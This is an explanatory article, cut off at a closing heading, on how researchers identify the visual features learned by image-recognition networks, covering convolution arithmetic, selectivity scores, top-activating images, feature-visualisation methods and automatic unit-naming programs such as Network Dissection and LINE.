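# Identifying the visual features that image-recognition networks have learned, and how far this works for face detection and land-cover classification

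## What does it mean for an image network to detect a feature?

An image-recognition network is a program that takes the pixels of a picture as numbers and outputs a description, such as the name of the object in it. Engineers design the network's layout, but a training procedure sets its internal numbers, or weights, by adjusting them until the outputs match the labels people gave to a large set of example pictures. Between the pixels and the label, the network computes thousands of intermediate signals. Some of these rise and fall with things a person could name, such as an edge at a certain slant, fur, or a wheel. Identifying a network's features means working out which visual pattern each signal responds to.

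People try to identify the features a network has learned because they can understand almost nothing from reading its weights, and because a network can score well on its test pictures for reasons that don't hold for other pictures. Claims about these features are easy to overstate. "This signal detects wheels" can mean several things, which need different kinds of evidence.

### How a convolutional network computes an activation

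Most of the research concerns convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, which the textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* still describes as a cornerstone of computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformers. A CNN slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the picture. At each stop it multiplies every pixel under the filter by the weight lying on top of it and adds up the products. Here is a filter for vertical edges, next to a scrap of a grey picture in which higher numbers are brighter:

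```
filter           picture
1   0  -1        10  10  10   2   2   2
1   0  -1        10  10  10   2   2   2
1   0  -1        10  10  10   2   2   2
```

When the filter covers the leftmost three columns, its left side contributes 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, its middle contributes 0 and its right side contributes −30, so the total is 0. One step to the right, it covers two bright columns and a dark one, and the total is 30 − 6 = 24. The next step also gives 24, and the last gives 6 − 6 = 0. The output is therefore 0, 24, 24, 0, which is zero on the flat areas and large at the edge.

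The network then adds a constant, the bias, and usually replaces any negative result with zero. With a bias of −4, the output becomes 0, 20, 20, 0. An edge that runs from dark to bright gives −24 before the bias is added, so its final output is zero. A horizontal edge also gives a final output of zero, because the left and right sides of the filter cover identical values.

"Vertical-edge detector" is a fair name for this filter, but it is a simplification. A flat patch of 2s with a single bright pixel of 26 in its left column gives 30 − 6 = 24, the same total as the edge. The filter reduces nine pixel values to one number, so a great many different patches produce the same response. Names for signals forty layers deep may simplify in the same way, and they are harder to check than the name of a filter with nine visible weights.

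In a real network, training finds the weights. *Convolutions for Images*, another textbook chapter, demonstrates this with an edge filter of two weights, 1 and −1. It computes the filter's output on a small picture, then starts a new filter at random values and corrects it ten times to bring its output closer to the original's. In one run the new filter ended at 1.04 and −0.93, although the procedure used only the picture and the original filter's output, with no description of an edge.

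A colour picture is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter applied to it has a separate grid of weights for each input grid, and the network sums the results into a single output map (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). Different filters produce different maps, and the next set of filters runs over those maps instead of the pixels. This is how a network can combine edges into arcs, and arcs into something like a wheel.

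*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the layout of AlexNet, a 2012 network that many later studies examine. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and four more rounds of filtering follow. Between some rounds, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Three final stages drop the spatial map and combine the values from all positions. The last stage has 1,000 outputs, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

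### Units, channels and receptive fields

A *unit*, or neuron, is a place in the network that computes one number for a given picture, and that number is the unit's *activation*. Units that apply the same filter at different positions make up a *channel*; the four outputs in the worked example belong to one channel. All the channels at the same depth make up a *layer*. Usage in the literature is looser. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses "unit" for a neuron, a channel or even a whole layer, so readers of the original papers have to check which one the writer means.

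A unit's *receptive field* is the region of the picture that can affect its activation. For the edge filter, it is 3 by 3 pixels. Adding a second layer of 3-by-3 filters gives a receptive field of 5 by 5, a third gives 7 by 7, and pooling makes it grow faster. This limits what a unit can detect, so a unit with a 7-by-7 receptive field cannot respond to the whole of a wheel 100 pixels across, even if its top-scoring pictures all show wheels. The limit is consistent with the usual finding, which *Learned Features* summarises, that early layers detect edges and simple textures, later layers detect more complex textures, and layers near the end detect objects and their parts.

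A vision transformer has no such limit. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and add a code for its position. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The layers then apply self-attention, which mixes into each patch's list a weighted share of every other patch's list. The network computes these weights afresh for each picture. A unit is one entry in one patch's list, and even in an early layer it can depend on the opposite corner of the image. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that in the lowest layers some parts of the attention mechanism drew on nearby patches and others on the whole picture, whereas receptive fields in a CNN began small and grew gradually. The transformers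 learned this local attention from data, and large ones trained only on ImageNet, without a much bigger collection first, did not develop it in their early layers.

### Directions and selectivity

A network doesn't necessarily represent each pattern with a single unit, so researchers also study *directions*, which are weighted sums of the activations of a layer's units. If three units have activations of 4, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, the direction's value is 2.5. A single unit is a direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. Directions become important when a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns.

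A *feature* is the visual pattern that a unit or direction responds to. Some writers use the word for the internal signal instead, including Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) in *Zoom In*, an influential essay on analysing image networks unit by unit. "The network has a wheel feature" can therefore refer either to the appearance of a wheel or to the number the network computes in response to it.

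*Selectivity* is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category of image than to others. A common formula, which Gale and colleagues set out, compares the mean activation on the category, μ_A, with the mean on everything else, μ_notA:

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

A unit that averages 6 on pictures with wheels and 2 on the rest scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a unit scores 0 if its average response is the same for every class and 1 if it responds to only one class.

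Because this formula uses averages, a unit can score high and still miss most pictures of its category. For example, a unit with an activation of 60 on one wheel picture in ten and 0 on the other nine has a mean of 6 on wheels. If its mean on everything else is 0.3, it scores about 0.9, even though it misses 90% of wheels. Gale and colleagues found a similar problem in AlexNet. The formula gave misleadingly high estimates, and the most selective units missed many pictures of their category, responded to many pictures outside it, or both. High selectivity is a reason to look at a unit more closely, but it isn't enough to make the unit a good detector.

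### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

What counts as a useful feature depends on what the network has to put out.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | A whole picture | One label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for every label |
| Face detection | A whole picture with any number of faces, or none | The position of each face, usually as a box with a confidence score |
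| Face recognition | A picture of a face, usually cropped to it | An identity, or a score for whether two pictures show the same person |
| Land-cover classification | A satellite or aerial image, often with infrared measurements as well as colour | A class such as forest, cropland, water or built-up land, for each pixel or each image patch |

A face detector has to respond alike to all faces and reject everything else, whereas a face recogniser has to respond differently to different faces. A unit with exactly the same activation on every face would be ideal for detection but useless for telling two people apart. A detector must also keep track of position, which a classifier can discard once it has classified an image as "car".

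Land-cover classification is a different problem because there is often no object to find. Every pixel belongs to some class, and a forest has no front or back. Also, at ten metres per pixel, a whole car is smaller than one pixel, so the image doesn't show the wheels and windows that help a network classify photographs.

### Three claims about a wheel unit

Suppose a network for classifying photographs contains a unit that fires (has a high activation) on wheels. This unit is hypothetical, but *Learned Features* shows a real one, in an image classifier named InceptionV1, whose activation peaks on wheels. We should distinguish three claims about the hypothetical unit.

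The claim that a unit responds to wheels is a claim about how its activations relate to the pictures it is shown. To test it, a researcher might collect 500 pictures with wheels and 500 without, and find high activations on 450 of the wheel pictures and 20 of the others. That would be good evidence, but most pictures of wheels also show roads, so the unit might be responding to roads instead. The researcher would want to test a wheel on a plain background and a road without traffic, as well as clocks and dinner plates, in case the unit responds to anything round.

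Olah and colleagues found strong evidence of this kind for units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Artificial drawings of curves activated the units as expected, while straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. When the researchers rotated a picture, one unit's activation fell and that of the unit for the next orientation rose. They concede that rare exceptions could still exist, but it would be unreasonable to deny that these units respond to curves. Such evidence is harder to get for wheels, because the full range of wheels is harder to draw than the full range of curves.

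A unit detects a feature only if the network uses the unit for its output. A unit's activation can track wheels accurately without affecting that output. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) therefore says that part of a model represents a concept only if it activates on instances of the concept *and* removing or altering that part changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. Observing activations can test only the first condition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, similarly distinguish methods that observe a network from methods that intervene in it.

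For the wheel unit, the simplest intervention is ablation, or switching the unit off. If this lowers the average probability for "car" from 0.90 to 0.55 on pictures of cars, but leaves the probability for "sailing boat" unchanged on pictures of boats, then the network was using the unit to recognise cars. If the probability for "car" stays at 0.90, the unit still responds to wheels, but the network did not need it for those pictures, perhaps because other units carry the same information. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

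A popular tool, the *attribution map*, estimates how much each part of one picture contributed to an output or an activation. It therefore shows where a network responded, but not what it responded to. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examine a network that estimates age from faces. For three people of very different ages, the maps all highlighted the area around the eyes. A further analysis of the network's channels pointed to large irises in the child, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows in the young adult, and heavy wrinkles in the oldest person. Similarly, for the wheel unit, a bright spot over the wheel arch does not show whether the network responded to the tyre, the hubcap, the curve of the bodywork or the shadow underneath.

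**The pattern explains what the network does with new images.** This is usually the claim people care about most, and it requires the most evidence. If wheels explain why the network labels an image "car", a researcher should be able to predict, before running it, that the probability of "car" will drop for cars up to their doors in snow and rise for a farmhouse with a cartwheel on the wall.

Those forecasts can fail even if the network does use the unit, because the ablation measured the unit's effect on ordinary photographs. In the snow, units for windows and headlights may be enough. *Learned Features* draws a similar conclusion too quickly. It imagines a network with a cleanly labelled unit for huskies, and reasons that if this unit depends on a snow unit, "we know" that the network will mistake a husky on snow for a wolf. But the dependence might be weak, and snout and fur might outweigh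 it, so the prediction still has to be tested on pictures of huskies on snow.

A unit whose activations successfully predict errors can also mislead. Suppose the wheel unit has no effect on the network's output, but the network makes most of its mistakes in crowded streets, where wheels are common. High activations would then predict errors fairly well, and a user might find that warning useful. But the wheels would not be causing the errors, so painting them out of the pictures would not correct them.

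## Which images make a unit respond most strongly?

Before researchers can test whether a unit responds to a particular feature, such as wheels, they need a reason to suspect that feature. For most units they start without one, so they usually find the images that produce the highest activations and look for what those images have in common. They either rank existing images or synthesise new ones.

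### Ranking the images in a dataset

To find the images that make a unit respond most strongly, a researcher runs a large collection of images through the trained network, records the unit's activation for each one, and examines the images with the highest activations. A channel produces a map of activations for each image, so the researcher first reduces the map to a single number, usually its mean or maximum.

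Top-activating images are easy to find, and they are real pictures, but they can only show what the collection contains. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that if every aeroplane in the collection is flying, the images can't show whether a unit that responds to aeroplanes also needs the sky. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) shows how much the choice of collection can matter. It used a program to label the same units twice, once with photographs from ADE20k and once with photographs from another collection, Pascal. Of 123 units with strong activations, 69 received labels for very different concepts. Only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both of their concepts, so polysemantic units don't explain most of the differences.

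Looking at only the top few images causes a different problem. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the channels of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, one at a time. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a score for how wrong the predicted probabilities are. They then added up each channel's effects, starting from the images that activated it most:

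| Images included | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

The top 15 images make up 0.03% of the collection, and each has more than eight times the average effect. But they are very few, and some popular programs for naming units look at only the top 15 or 100 images. In channel 136, images of snow and skiing produced the highest activations, and images of dog-like animals produced lower ones. Anyone who looked only at the top images would call it a snow channel and miss its response to dog-like animals.

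*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents one of these naming programs, reports a similar drift. Its descriptions suited the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed concepts only slightly related to the description. Part of this drift is unavoidable because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, or 0.1% of the total, so even a perfect detector of one breed of dog would run out of correct images after the top 0.1%. The important distinction is between images further down that follow a pattern of their own, as the dogs in channel 136 seem to, and images that just loosely resemble the ones at the top.

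The middle of the list can be useful for another reason. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) recommends looking at mid-range activations of output-layer units, because mislabelled pictures turn up there, as do pictures that don't fit a coincidental association the network has learned. If a network associates cows with grass, a cow on a beach is more likely to be in the middle than at the top.

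### Synthesising an image by gradient ascent

Feature visualisation does without the dataset. The network's weights stay fixed, and a program adjusts the pixels to find the image x that gives the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty, or regulariser, that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a unit has only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights (3, 4), so its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. If the input can be any size, no input gives the largest activation, because doubling the input doubles the activation. Among inputs of length 1 (x₁² + x₂² = 1), the one with the largest activation points in the same direction as the weights. The weights have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so this input is (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8), and its activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

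Gradient ascent finds this point step by step. A penalty of 2.5(x₁² + x₂²) can stand in for the length limit. The gradient, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest, is then (3 − 5x₁, 4 − 5x₂). Starting from (0, 0) and moving by a tenth of the gradient each time gives:

```
step   input            activation
0      (0, 0)           0
1      (0.3, 0.4)       2.5
2      (0.45, 0.6)      3.75
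3      (0.525, 0.7)     4.375
```

Each step halves the remaining distance to (0.6, 0.8).

If one of the two inputs is zero in every natural image, the best natural images of length 1 are (0, 1), with an activation of 4, and (1, 0), with an activation of 3. Ranking would put (0, 1) first, which suggests that only the second input matters. The synthetic image shows that both inputs matter, and in what proportion, but it never occurs naturally.

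A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs instead of two, and the unit is no longer linear, so the gradient changes as the image changes. Otherwise the procedure is the same. The program starts from random noise, works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly, and repeats. In *Feature Visualization*, whose recipe many later studies follow, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 steps per image. They usually maximised a whole channel rather than a unit at one position. For a class such as "car", they maximised the network's raw score rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

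They argued that synthesis separates what causes a high activation from what merely accompanies it. If a unit responds only to aeroplanes, for example, the synthesised image need not include sky. However, the image can be very unlike anything the unit normally receives. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, synthesised images for a model that predicts brain-scan responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, their images produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. They regard such images as super-stimuli rather than typical examples.

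### Why the image needs a regulariser

Without a penalty, gradient ascent on a real network produces an image that activates the unit very strongly but looks like static, full of fine, meaningless patterns. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network err. The network's layout seems to be part of the cause. Pooling, and filters that skip positions, leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and the ascent copies it into the image.

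Up to 2023, most research on feature visualisation was a search for better regularisers. Early ones penalised total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurred the image at every step, but both methods also suppress genuine edges. Another approach was to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which discourages patterns that produce a strong response only at one exact alignment. The 2017 recipe shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and changed its size by up to 5%.

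Some researchers instead limited the search to images that a second, generative network could produce. These images were the most photorealistic, but nobody could be sure which details came from the network under study and which from the generator. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all these methods on a spectrum from unregularised search, which produces noise, to ranking the images in a dataset. Each gain in realism therefore brings back some of the risk of mistaking something that merely appears alongside the cause of a unit's response for the cause itself.

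Later methods work on the image's frequency spectrum. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness and colour, from slow ones that make up broad areas to rapid ones that make up fine detail. The 2017 recipe adjusts these waves instead of the pixels and boosts the slow ones. It worked on the networks of the time but failed on deeper ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that images the recipe made for a vision transformer had far more energy in the rapid waves than ImageNet photographs did.

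Their own method, MACO, removes this freedom. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images and lets gradient ascent change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves back into an image. MACO fixes the magnitudes because, in experiments, people recognised objects mainly from phase. Fixing them halves the number of values to adjust and removes the need for a penalty weight λ. MACO also needs only two random alterations, cropping and added noise.

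To compare MACO with the older recipe, Fel and colleagues gave images made for one network to six others. One of these, ConvNeXt, recognised the intended class in 96% of the MACO images made for FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and in 52% of the older recipe's. The gap was smaller when MobileNet was given images made for another transformer: it recognised the class in 48% of MACO's images and 37% of the older recipe's.

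However, the more realistic images activated the network less strongly. On FlexiViT, MACO's images reached an average class score of 5.12. Removing the cropping, the noise and a final masking step raised the score to 11.7 but moved the images further from natural ones. MACO's fixed magnitudes could also hide a fine texture that a network relies on, if photographs rarely contain much of it. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative visualisation may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

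### One unit, several kinds of picture

Gradient ascent usually produces one image, although a unit may respond to several very different ones. A "grocery store" unit, for example, has to respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront seen from the car park. Older methods tended to mix fragments of such different views in a single image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) produced separate images of them for a near-copy of AlexNet by changing only the image from which gradient ascent started.

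For each class unit, "Multifaceted Feature Visualization" grouped the roughly 1,300 training images of the class into ten clusters by the similarity of their activations in a late layer, then averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre. Gradient ascent started from each of these blurry averages instead of from noise. For the "bell pepper" unit, this produced images of a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For the "movie theater" unit, it produced images of rows of seats inside, and of the facade by day and by night.

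The final image is sometimes more than a sharpened version of the average it started from. For example, starting from the average of a cluster of stuffed-pepper images produced a whole pepper. The network might not respond to stuffing, or whole peppers might be so common that the ascent produces them from almost any starting image. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers also choose the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures don't mean that a unit has ten facets.

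For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most. This method failed for some units. For one unit in the first of the network's final three stages, it generated an image resembling a turtle wearing goggles. The images that activated this unit most included turtles and scuba divers, but also sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The method still produced the turtle when it started from an average of human faces or of cars.

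Nguyen and colleagues considered several explanations. The unit might respond to "something underwater", or to a rounded outline that vaguely resembles goggles. It might also be one part of a code spread over many units and have no meaning of its own. Two kinds of attribution map did not show which explanation was right, and the researchers concluded that it was unclear what feature the unit detects. They say the same of many other units in that layer and the next.

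The 2017 recipe gets variety more simply, by synthesising several images at once and rewarding differences between them. For one channel, a single synthesised image looked like the top of a dog's head, but the varied set suggested that the channel responds to fur texture. The dataset supported this, since a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture also activated the channel. Another channel's set showed cats, foxes and cars, so that channel appears to be polysemantic. Such cases are one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

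### When the picture has little to do with the unit's normal work

All of this assumes that the images that make a unit respond most strongly also explain how it responds to ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) challenged that assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*.

Researchers have built networks in which feature visualisation gives a misleading picture of what a unit responds to. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image and switches the unit's behaviour to match. A unit can then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a doughnut. They used these circuits to make the visualisation of every unit in the last layer show another unit's picture, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company that wanted to mislead an outside auditor might alter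 its own network this way, though few others would.

Their test on an unaltered InceptionV1 is more troubling for everyday research. They synthesised an image for each class with the 2017 method, fed it back through the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those from photographs of the class. If a synthetic cat image shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those from cat photographs about as little as those from photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

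Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic cat need not have realistic edges and colours, which could explain the mismatch in the early layers, but the mismatch also appears in layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. Their test covered only one network, one recipe for making the synthetic images, and units in the output layer.

They also proved limits on what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose a researcher knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. In general, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error on new images than always guessing the midpoint, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new activation will be nearer the highest or the lowest.

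The unit with weights (3, 4) shows why. Let each input range from 0 to 1, as pixel values often do. The best input is now (1, 1), which gives an activation of 7, and the worst is (0, 0), which gives 0. A unit with weights (6, 1) has the same best and worst inputs, with the same activations. But on the input (1, 0), the first unit gives 3, below the midpoint of 3.5, while the second gives 6. This problem did not show up under the earlier length limit, because the best input then pointed in the same direction as the weights.

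This result concerns guarantees, so it does not show how often visualisations of real units mislead. The same logic applies to top-activating images, which also come from one end of the activation range. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisations useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which synthesises images for a network that classifies tissue samples, similarly advises against reading these images as faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

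### What current studies use

Ranking is still common, with adjustments. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies it to directions from a sparse autoencoder. These directions often respond to a single patch in early layers, so a full top-activating image reveals little, and the paper shows the top patches instead. Some papers also still use the older style of synthesis. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 method to visualise directions for concepts such as "boat", and *SALVE* (2025) combines a total-variation penalty with random transformations to visualise sparse-autoencoder directions.

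MACO's success depends on what it visualises. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found the six units that contributed most to the network's prediction for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used MACO to synthesise an image that activated those six units, then checked whether the network gave it the original label. ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time. A vision transformer did so 11% of the time, but this rose to 99% when they used sparse-autoencoder directions instead of units.

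Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stopped maximising activation altogether. Their method adjusts an image until the spread of activations in each channel of several layers matches that of real reference images. For a hidden unit, the references are its top-activating patches, and the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit. They tested how often a network assigned a synthetic image to the class it was made for:

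| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-16 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 60.1% | 25.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 66.1% | 44.3% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.8% |

MACO's scores here are hard to reconcile with the much better ones that Fel and colleagues reported, although the networks and image sizes differed. VITAL does much better than the other methods, but it does so by copying statistics of real images, which makes it more dependent on the dataset, as ranking is. It would also have an advantage in the layer-by-layer test that Geirhos and colleagues proposed, because it optimises for something close to what that test measures.

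A 2026 method brings back generative networks. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the answer should be a whole distribution of images rather than one winner. They start from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and make each image more likely the more it activates the feature:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(βa(x))

With β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and a larger β favours stronger activation. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, approximates p(x). On 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a recent vision network, the method scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO at a similar activation. This score doesn't measure whether people understand the pictures, and a good-looking picture can still misrepresent the feature. Using a diffusion model also brings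 back the doubt about which details come from the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

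## How is a unit given a name, and how is the name checked?

To name a unit, someone has to describe what its top-activating or synthetic images have in common. This is manageable for a few dozen units but not for the thousands in a modern network, so researchers have written programs that name units automatically. The programs differ in where they get candidate names and how they score them, and much of the disagreement about what networks detect results from differences in scoring.

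### Network Dissection

Network Dissection measures how well a channel's activations outline a concept in a picture. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. The method needs pictures with labelled regions, so they merged several existing collections into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and whole scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

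For each channel, the program then does the following:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the channel's activation map.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the labelled image and marks the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, it counts the pixels that are both marked and labelled (the intersection) and those that are marked, labelled or both (the union). It adds up each count over all the images and divides the first total by the second.
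5. It names the channel after the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels that have both the channel's mark and the label, divided by the number that have at least one of them. Suppose a channel marks 400 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 600, and 200 pixels have both. Adding 400 and 600 counts those 200 pixels twice, so the union is 400 + 600 − 200 = 800, and the score is 200 / 800 = 0.25.

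That is far above 0.04, although half of the marked pixels lie outside the lamps and two-thirds of the lamp pixels are unmarked. With the same areas, an overlap of 39 pixels would be enough for the unit to get the name, since 39 / 961 is about 0.041. More than 90% of the marked area would then lie outside the lamps.

The threshold in step 2 explains part of this leniency. If sky filled 10% of the pixels, a channel that marked 0.5% of the pixels, all of them sky, would score only 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 and barely pass. If lamps filled 0.05% of the pixels, a channel that marked all of them, plus nine times as much area elsewhere, would score 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. A low score can therefore come from a channel that marks only the named object but misses most of it, or from one that mostly marks other things.

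Zhou, Bau and colleagues call any unit that passes the cut-off a "detector", which is a generous use of the word. They report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank by that number. The cut-off is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for confirming what a particular unit detects.

However, the lenient threshold of 0.04 does not fully explain why units match human concepts. The researchers also replaced a layer's units with randomly rotated directions, which together carry exactly the same information. The network could still tell images apart, but the rotated directions no longer matched human concepts. If almost any signal could pass the threshold, they would have matched about as well as the original units.

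People compared the names with 15 top-activating images per unit and found that they fit best in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and less well in earlier layers and for textures. For one unit, people chose "windows" where the program assigned "chequered". Both describe a grid of panes, and the top images alone aren't enough to tell which is right. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly however reliably it responds, and the choice of collection can change a name entirely, as in the comparison of ADE20k with Pascal.

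### Names from outside a fixed list

Vision-language models removed the need for labelled regions. The best known, CLIP, was trained on captioned pictures to turn images and phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar when a phrase suits an image. CLIP-Dissect uses these similarities to match a unit's activations to words, so it needs only unlabelled photographs and a vocabulary, such as 3,000 common English words. Other programs generate descriptions. MILAN uses a captioning network trained on human-written descriptions, while Describe-and-Dissect captions crops of the most active regions and uses a language model to condense the captions. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) explores whether vision-language models produce better names when the prompt includes contrastive examples, and extends the idea to pictures of skin lesions.

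*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, April 2026) names a unit by repeatedly proposing names and testing them. It starts with ten ImageNet class names: the five whose photographs activate the unit most, and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model receives the names tried so far, with their scores, and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures from the new name, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the name's score. After ten rounds, the language model receives the three highest-scoring names and proposes a broader one that might cover them all. The program scores that name too, then gives the unit the name with the highest score.

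For one unit, the early names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". Later rounds produced "weightlifting", which scored higher, and the final step produced "table-based exercise", which scored lower than "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied 25% of the winning names, and the rest came from the starting vocabulary. The search failed on a unit associated with graduation attire because none of the starting names led towards that concept. For a polysemantic unit, which responds to several patterns, the search may explore only one of them.

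Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other programs, including INVERT, which searches for combinations of existing labels, on 100 units from each of six trained networks. AUC is the chance that a generated picture of the named thing activates the unit more than a control picture does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The correlation, which would be 1 if perfect, is between the unit's activations on real photographs and another vision-language model's scores for how well each photograph suits the name.

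| Program | Average AUC | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE comes first on both measures, but its AUC makes its names look much better than its correlation does. The AUC test used the same image generator as LINE. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell, though it stayed ahead of the other programs. The correlation avoids that problem, but it is tiny for all four programs. The model that judges the photographs may be partly responsible. Even so, an AUC of 0.95 clearly doesn't mean that a name accounts for 95% of what a unit does. Describe-and-Dissect had the higher correlation on both networks trained to recognise places, and a software bug lowered its results on the transformers.

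A more direct check was to edit the named object out of a photograph. Removing a volcano and a steam train reduced the activations of two units almost to zero. In other pictures the editing program failed to remove the object or left artefacts, so a failed test did not always mean the name was wrong.

### Testing a name before accepting it

LINE always returns its best name for a unit, even if none fits well. The method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) can reject poor names. It first selects units with a clear preference, meaning their 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times the median. It takes the 20 images that activate each unit most, crops them to the most active region, and groups the crops by similarity, since a unit may respond to more than one thing. CLIP then picks two names for each group from a fixed list.

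The method checks a name by having an image generator make pictures of what the name describes. The *activation rate* is the share of those pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs did. One unit in ResNet-18 received two names, "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat", both based on the images that activated it most strongly. Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so the method would keep only "Curly Dense Coat".

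On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.3% for the method's names and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect's. This comparison favors the method because it discards every name with a below-average rate before averaging the rest, which would raise the average for any set of names. Of the two names above, discarding the one with the lower rate raises the average from 0.62 to 0.98. The method's average on ResNet-50 before verification was 72.9%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect, although the method had already skipped units without a clear preference.

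Each unit in the network's final layer stands for a known class, so its name can be compared with the correct one. Verification raised the average similarity between the two from 0.766 to 0.791, so the step seems to help. However, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.787 with the same word list, which means the method's advantage in activation rate almost disappears when names are tested for correctness. The method also depends on the generator's ability to draw the named thing, and its activation rate dropped to 75.5% on a network trained on satellite images.

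### Names that are too narrow or too broad

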